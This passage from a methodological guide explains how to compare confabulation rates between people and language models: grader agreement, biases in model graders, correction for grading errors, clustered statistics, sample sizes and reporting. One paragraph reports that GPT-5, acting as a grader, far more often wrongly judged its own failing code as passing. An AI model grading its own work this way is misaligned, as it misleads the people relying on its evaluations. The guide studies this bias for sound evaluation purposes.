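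A fairer method is to have the same blinded graders rate the harm of every error. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians used a three-level safety scale to grade advice to people with diabetes, written by either a model or clinicians. Each source's answers received 432 ratings. The clinicians' answers received 42 ratings at level 1 and the model's received 40, and each received three at level 2. The blinding was poor, since 87.5% of the graders' definite guesses about the source were right, but the counts are easy to compare.

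Combining errors of different severity into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose a person makes 12 minor errors, and a model makes four minor errors and one serious one. If a serious error counts as ten minor ones, the person scores 12 and the model 14. If it counts as five, the model scores 9 and looks better. The evaluator should choose the weights before grading and publish the number of errors at each severity level.

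### What agreement between graders means

At least two graders should mark the same answers independently. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three cognitive science students at the University of Ljubljana mark 608 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for their paper *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*. The students' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.605 for a single grader and 0.821 for the average of three.

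The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers. With one grader, about 60% of the variation reflects the answers and 40% reflects disagreement between graders. Averaging three graders cancels out some of the disagreement and raises the share to 82%. The higher figure follows from the lower one by a standard formula:

3 × 0.605 / (1 + 2 × 0.605) = 0.821

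This figure is therefore not separate evidence that the students agreed, and it applies only if the evaluator uses the average of all three marks. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take six graders. Neither figure is the percentage of answers on which the students agreed, and neither shows that they were right.

Agreement also depends on how common confabulations are. Česnik and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke confabulation, and 59% of the answers contained some. Suppose graders catch 90% of confabulations, wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, and make their mistakes independently. Their single-grader figure would be about 0.71 if 59% of the answers contained confabulations, but about 0.41 if only 5% did, even though the graders were just as good. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on the answers being compared, separately for people's answers and models' answers.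 The Ljubljana students marked only a model's answers, so their agreement figure doesn't cover people's answers.

### Using a model as the grader

A model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it may prefer text written by models. In the experiment in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. In a reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) notes that the models chose model-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. There was no clear sign that a model preferred its own text to other models' text, so a grader from a different company may share the bias.

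Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found that nine mostly small models rarely chose a human summary over a model's, even when both were about 100 words long. They don't report human judgements of the same pairs, so they can't rule out that the models' summaries were sometimes better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) does report such judgements. People found human and model stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while the model grader gave every model-written story a perfect score on several measures.

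These experiments measured graders' preferences, and a grader who prefers a text might still mark its facts correctly. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, come closer to testing this. They gave four models a marking scheme and 448 mathematics answers to grade, 224 by high-school students and 224 by models. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the models'. The other three graders were also less accurate on the students' answers. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, none of the marks differed by two points.

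Rewriting the answers in a different style didn't close the gap, so hiding the source may not be enough to make a model grade people fairly. The software that transcribed the students' handwriting may have caused some of the difficulty. Gemini also often erred in the students' favour, giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there, which in a confabulation test would make people look better than they were.

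Model graders can favour their own output even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code would pass a test. When the code failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it would pass if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. For most other graders the ratio was between about 1 and 2. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, at 97%, so high accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias. In a separate test of instruction-following, taking the majority vote of five models reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Żatuchin's data may show no such preference because they came from older models choosing between descriptions.

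Formatting and labels can also affect how models grade answers. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model graders preferred text with headings and bullet points 17 to 40 percentage points more often than two human readers did, though on only 30 pairs. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when its label named a rival company's model. The evaluator should therefore remove names from labels and file names as well as from the text.

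For short answers with a clear answer key, a model grader is probably good enough if people check a sample of its grades. For long answers, human experts should grade at least a sample of both the human answers and the model answers.

### Correcting for grading errors

Suppose 5% of answers are confabulations, and graders catch 90% of these but wrongly flag 5% of sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they will flag on average 45 of the 50 confabulations and 47.5 of the 950 sound answers. The observed rate is 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and just over half of the flagged answers are sound.

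Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In terms of confabulation, it is

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5%. The evaluator estimates the catch rate and false-flag rate by having experts carefully re-mark a sample of the graded answers.

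The correction's reliability depends on that sample. Suppose the graders marked 1,000 independent answers, and the experts re-marked 100 confabulations and 100 sound answers. The corrected rate would be 5%, plus or minus about five points by Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula. Re-marking 1,000 sound answers instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 2.6 points. When confabulations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, so the experts should spend most of their time on sound answers.

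As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the correction becomes unstable if graders flag sound answers almost as often as confabulations, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The formula can also give a negative rate, such as about −2% when the observed rate is 3% and the false-flag rate is 5%. A negative rate usually means that the re-marked sample was too small or unlike the main set. The formula also cannot make up for a grader that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a model grader that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A near-zero rate from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate.

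#### When graders err differently on people and models

Applying the same correction for grading errors to people and models can make a false difference larger. This would happen if both had a true confabulation rate of 5% and graders caught 90% of confabulations from each, but wrongly flagged 10% of people's sound answers and 5% of the model's.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
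| Observed rate | 14% | 9.25% |
| Corrected with the average false-flag rate (7.5%) | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Corrected with each side's own false-flag rate | 5% | 5% |

The average correction widens the gap from 4.75 to 5.8 points, when there should be no gap. The evaluator therefore needs separate error rates for people and for each model.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when an automatic grader labelled six models' replies to several kinds of prompt about invented cities, films and scientists. The grader's overall F1 score, which combines how many false claims it caught with how often its flags were right, was a respectable 0.916, but its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. Some of that range may be chance, because there were 48 replies for each prompt.

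Crayton then compared two prompts in 300 matched cases. According to the automatic grader, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised false claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. A second grader put the difference at 2.3 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. The result therefore depended on the grader, and because the second grader was also a model, the experiment doesn't show which grader was right.

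Correcting each prompt separately also gave an inconclusive result. For another pair of prompts, the correction reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an uncertainty range of −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false-flag rates takes about 292 sound answers from each condition. If an evaluator can't collect that many from both people and the model, it is better to have experts mark a smaller set of matched answers directly and report those results.

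### Why answers aren't independent

Answers from the same person are correlated because some people bluff more than others. This was one weakness of Marín's 212 answers, which all came from a single writer. Answers to the same question are also correlated, because a confusing question can mislead nearly everyone.

Treating related answers as independent makes results look too precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated margins of error for models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margins up to three times as wide. Żatuchin found a similar effect in the experiment on product, paper and film descriptions. The models' preference for their own text looked highly significant when he treated every choice as independent, but it could easily have been due to chance when he compared models instead of single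 choices.

A mixed-effects model is a statistical method that handles both kinds of dependence. For the probability p that a respondent answers a question falsely, the equation is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × M + respondent effect + question effect

M is 1 for the language model and 0 for a person, so b measures the difference between them. The respondent effect is higher for people who bluff more, and the question effect is higher for questions that mislead more respondents. Standard statistical software estimates how widely both effects vary and uses that variation to calculate the margin of error around b. Because b is on a logarithmic scale, the evaluator should convert the result into percentages.

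The basic equation assumes that, apart from an overall difference between people and the model, each question is equally misleading for both. This is doubtful, since people's confidence barely correlated with the models' in the yes-or-no experiment by Sun and colleagues. With enough data, the evaluator can let each question's effect differ between people and the model.

An alternative is to calculate simple averages and widen their margins of error to account for clustering, as Miller did. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the two approaches as a check, because they can differ when some groups of answers are more alike than others. Both approaches need enough groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 and warns that tests on panels of 11 to 20 models produce false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of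 the intended 5%.

If the evaluator also corrects for grading errors, the margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with a simulation that repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of scientific papers and slightly different error rates for the grader. A study of confabulation could do the same, but randomly select people instead of papers.

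#### Repeated runs of one model

A model asked the same question 100 times is still one respondent, like a person who answers repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. The runs show how much that model's answers vary by chance under particular settings, but they can't show how other models would behave.

Repeated runs still help measure the model's average rate on each question. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs per question reduce the variance of the overall estimate by a third, and four reduce it by half. Further runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total, because the choice of questions also adds uncertainty. The evaluator should average the runs for each question before analysing the results.

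Miller also advises against reducing the randomness of the model's answers just to get steadier results, since this can change the average score. In one of his examples, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. The test should use the same settings that users get.

A claim about language models in general requires testing several models from different developers. Even then, the models may share training data and methods, so ten models probably provide less evidence than ten independent respondents.

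### How many people to test

An evaluator needs about 686 independent answers from humans and another 686 from the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between confabulation rates of 10% and 15%. This assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

People's answers aren't independent, so the evaluator has to multiply this number by the "design effect", which GYROval gives as

1 + ρ × (n − 1)

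Here n is the number of questions per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 4.9, so each person's 40 answers give about as much information as eight independent ones. The study needs about 3,360 human answers, or about 84 people.

| Questions per person | Correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
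| 40 | 0.1 | 84 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 76 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 218 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 130 |

Doubling the number of questions reduces the number of people needed by only eight, while a higher correlation increases it by more than a hundred. A small pilot study can help estimate the correlation. The calculation should include only questions that count towards the rate. For example, if ten of each person's 40 questions are unanswerable and the main comparison uses only those ten, the evaluator needs 130 people.

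Grading errors increase the sample size needed. If graders catch 90% of confabulations and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, true rates of 10% and 15% become observed rates of 13.5% and 17.75%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 1,145 independent answers per side, or about 140 people answering 40 questions each. Improving the grading may therefore be cheaper than recruiting more people.

The model needs to answer many different questions too. If everyone answers the same 40 questions, the result may depend heavily on which 40 were chosen. A better design draws each person's questions at random from a pool of about 700 and has the model answer the whole pool. Comparing people and the model question by question then makes the result more precise, provided the same questions tend to be hard for both.

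### What to report

The main result should be a full outcome table, because readers may disagree about how to count hedges or which denominator to use. The table below is for a hypothetical study in which 130 people each received 30 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions.

| Outcome | People, answerable | Model, answerable | People, unanswerable | Model, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45% | 70% | – | – |
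| Partly right | 5% | 4% | – | – |
| False, stated as fact | 12% | 14% | 10% | 15% |
| False, but hedged | 8% | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Abstained or rejected the question | 30% | 10% | 81% | 82% |
| Number of answers | 3,900 | 2,100 | 1,300 | 700 |

The model stated falsehoods as fact on 15% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 10% for people. If hedged answers also count, the rates are almost equal, at 18% for the model and 19% for people.

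The average human rate also needs a margin of error and a description of how much people varied. Useful figures include the median, the range covering the middle half of people, and the share of people the language model outperforms, as Burnell and colleagues suggest. Raw scores exaggerate the differences between people when each person answers only a few questions. For example, someone who invents an answer 10% of the time has about a one in three chance of a perfect score on ten questions. The mixed-effects model can estimate how much people really differ.

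The report should include the grading instructions, the agreement between graders, and how often they correctly guessed whether a person or the model wrote an answer. It should also give the share of confabulations the graders caught and the share of sound answers they wrongly flagged, separately for human and model answers. It should show the results before and after any correction for these grading errors. Publishing the original answers, with personal details removed, lets other researchers grade them again.

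The headline claim should name the model, the people, the task and the conditions. For the imaginary study, it could be "Without web search, this model confidently described invented animals and products in 15% of its answers, compared with 10% for 130 British adults recruited online, when both could say 'I don't know'." Shortening this to "people make things up less than AI" would extend the claim to models, people and tasks that the evaluator never tested.
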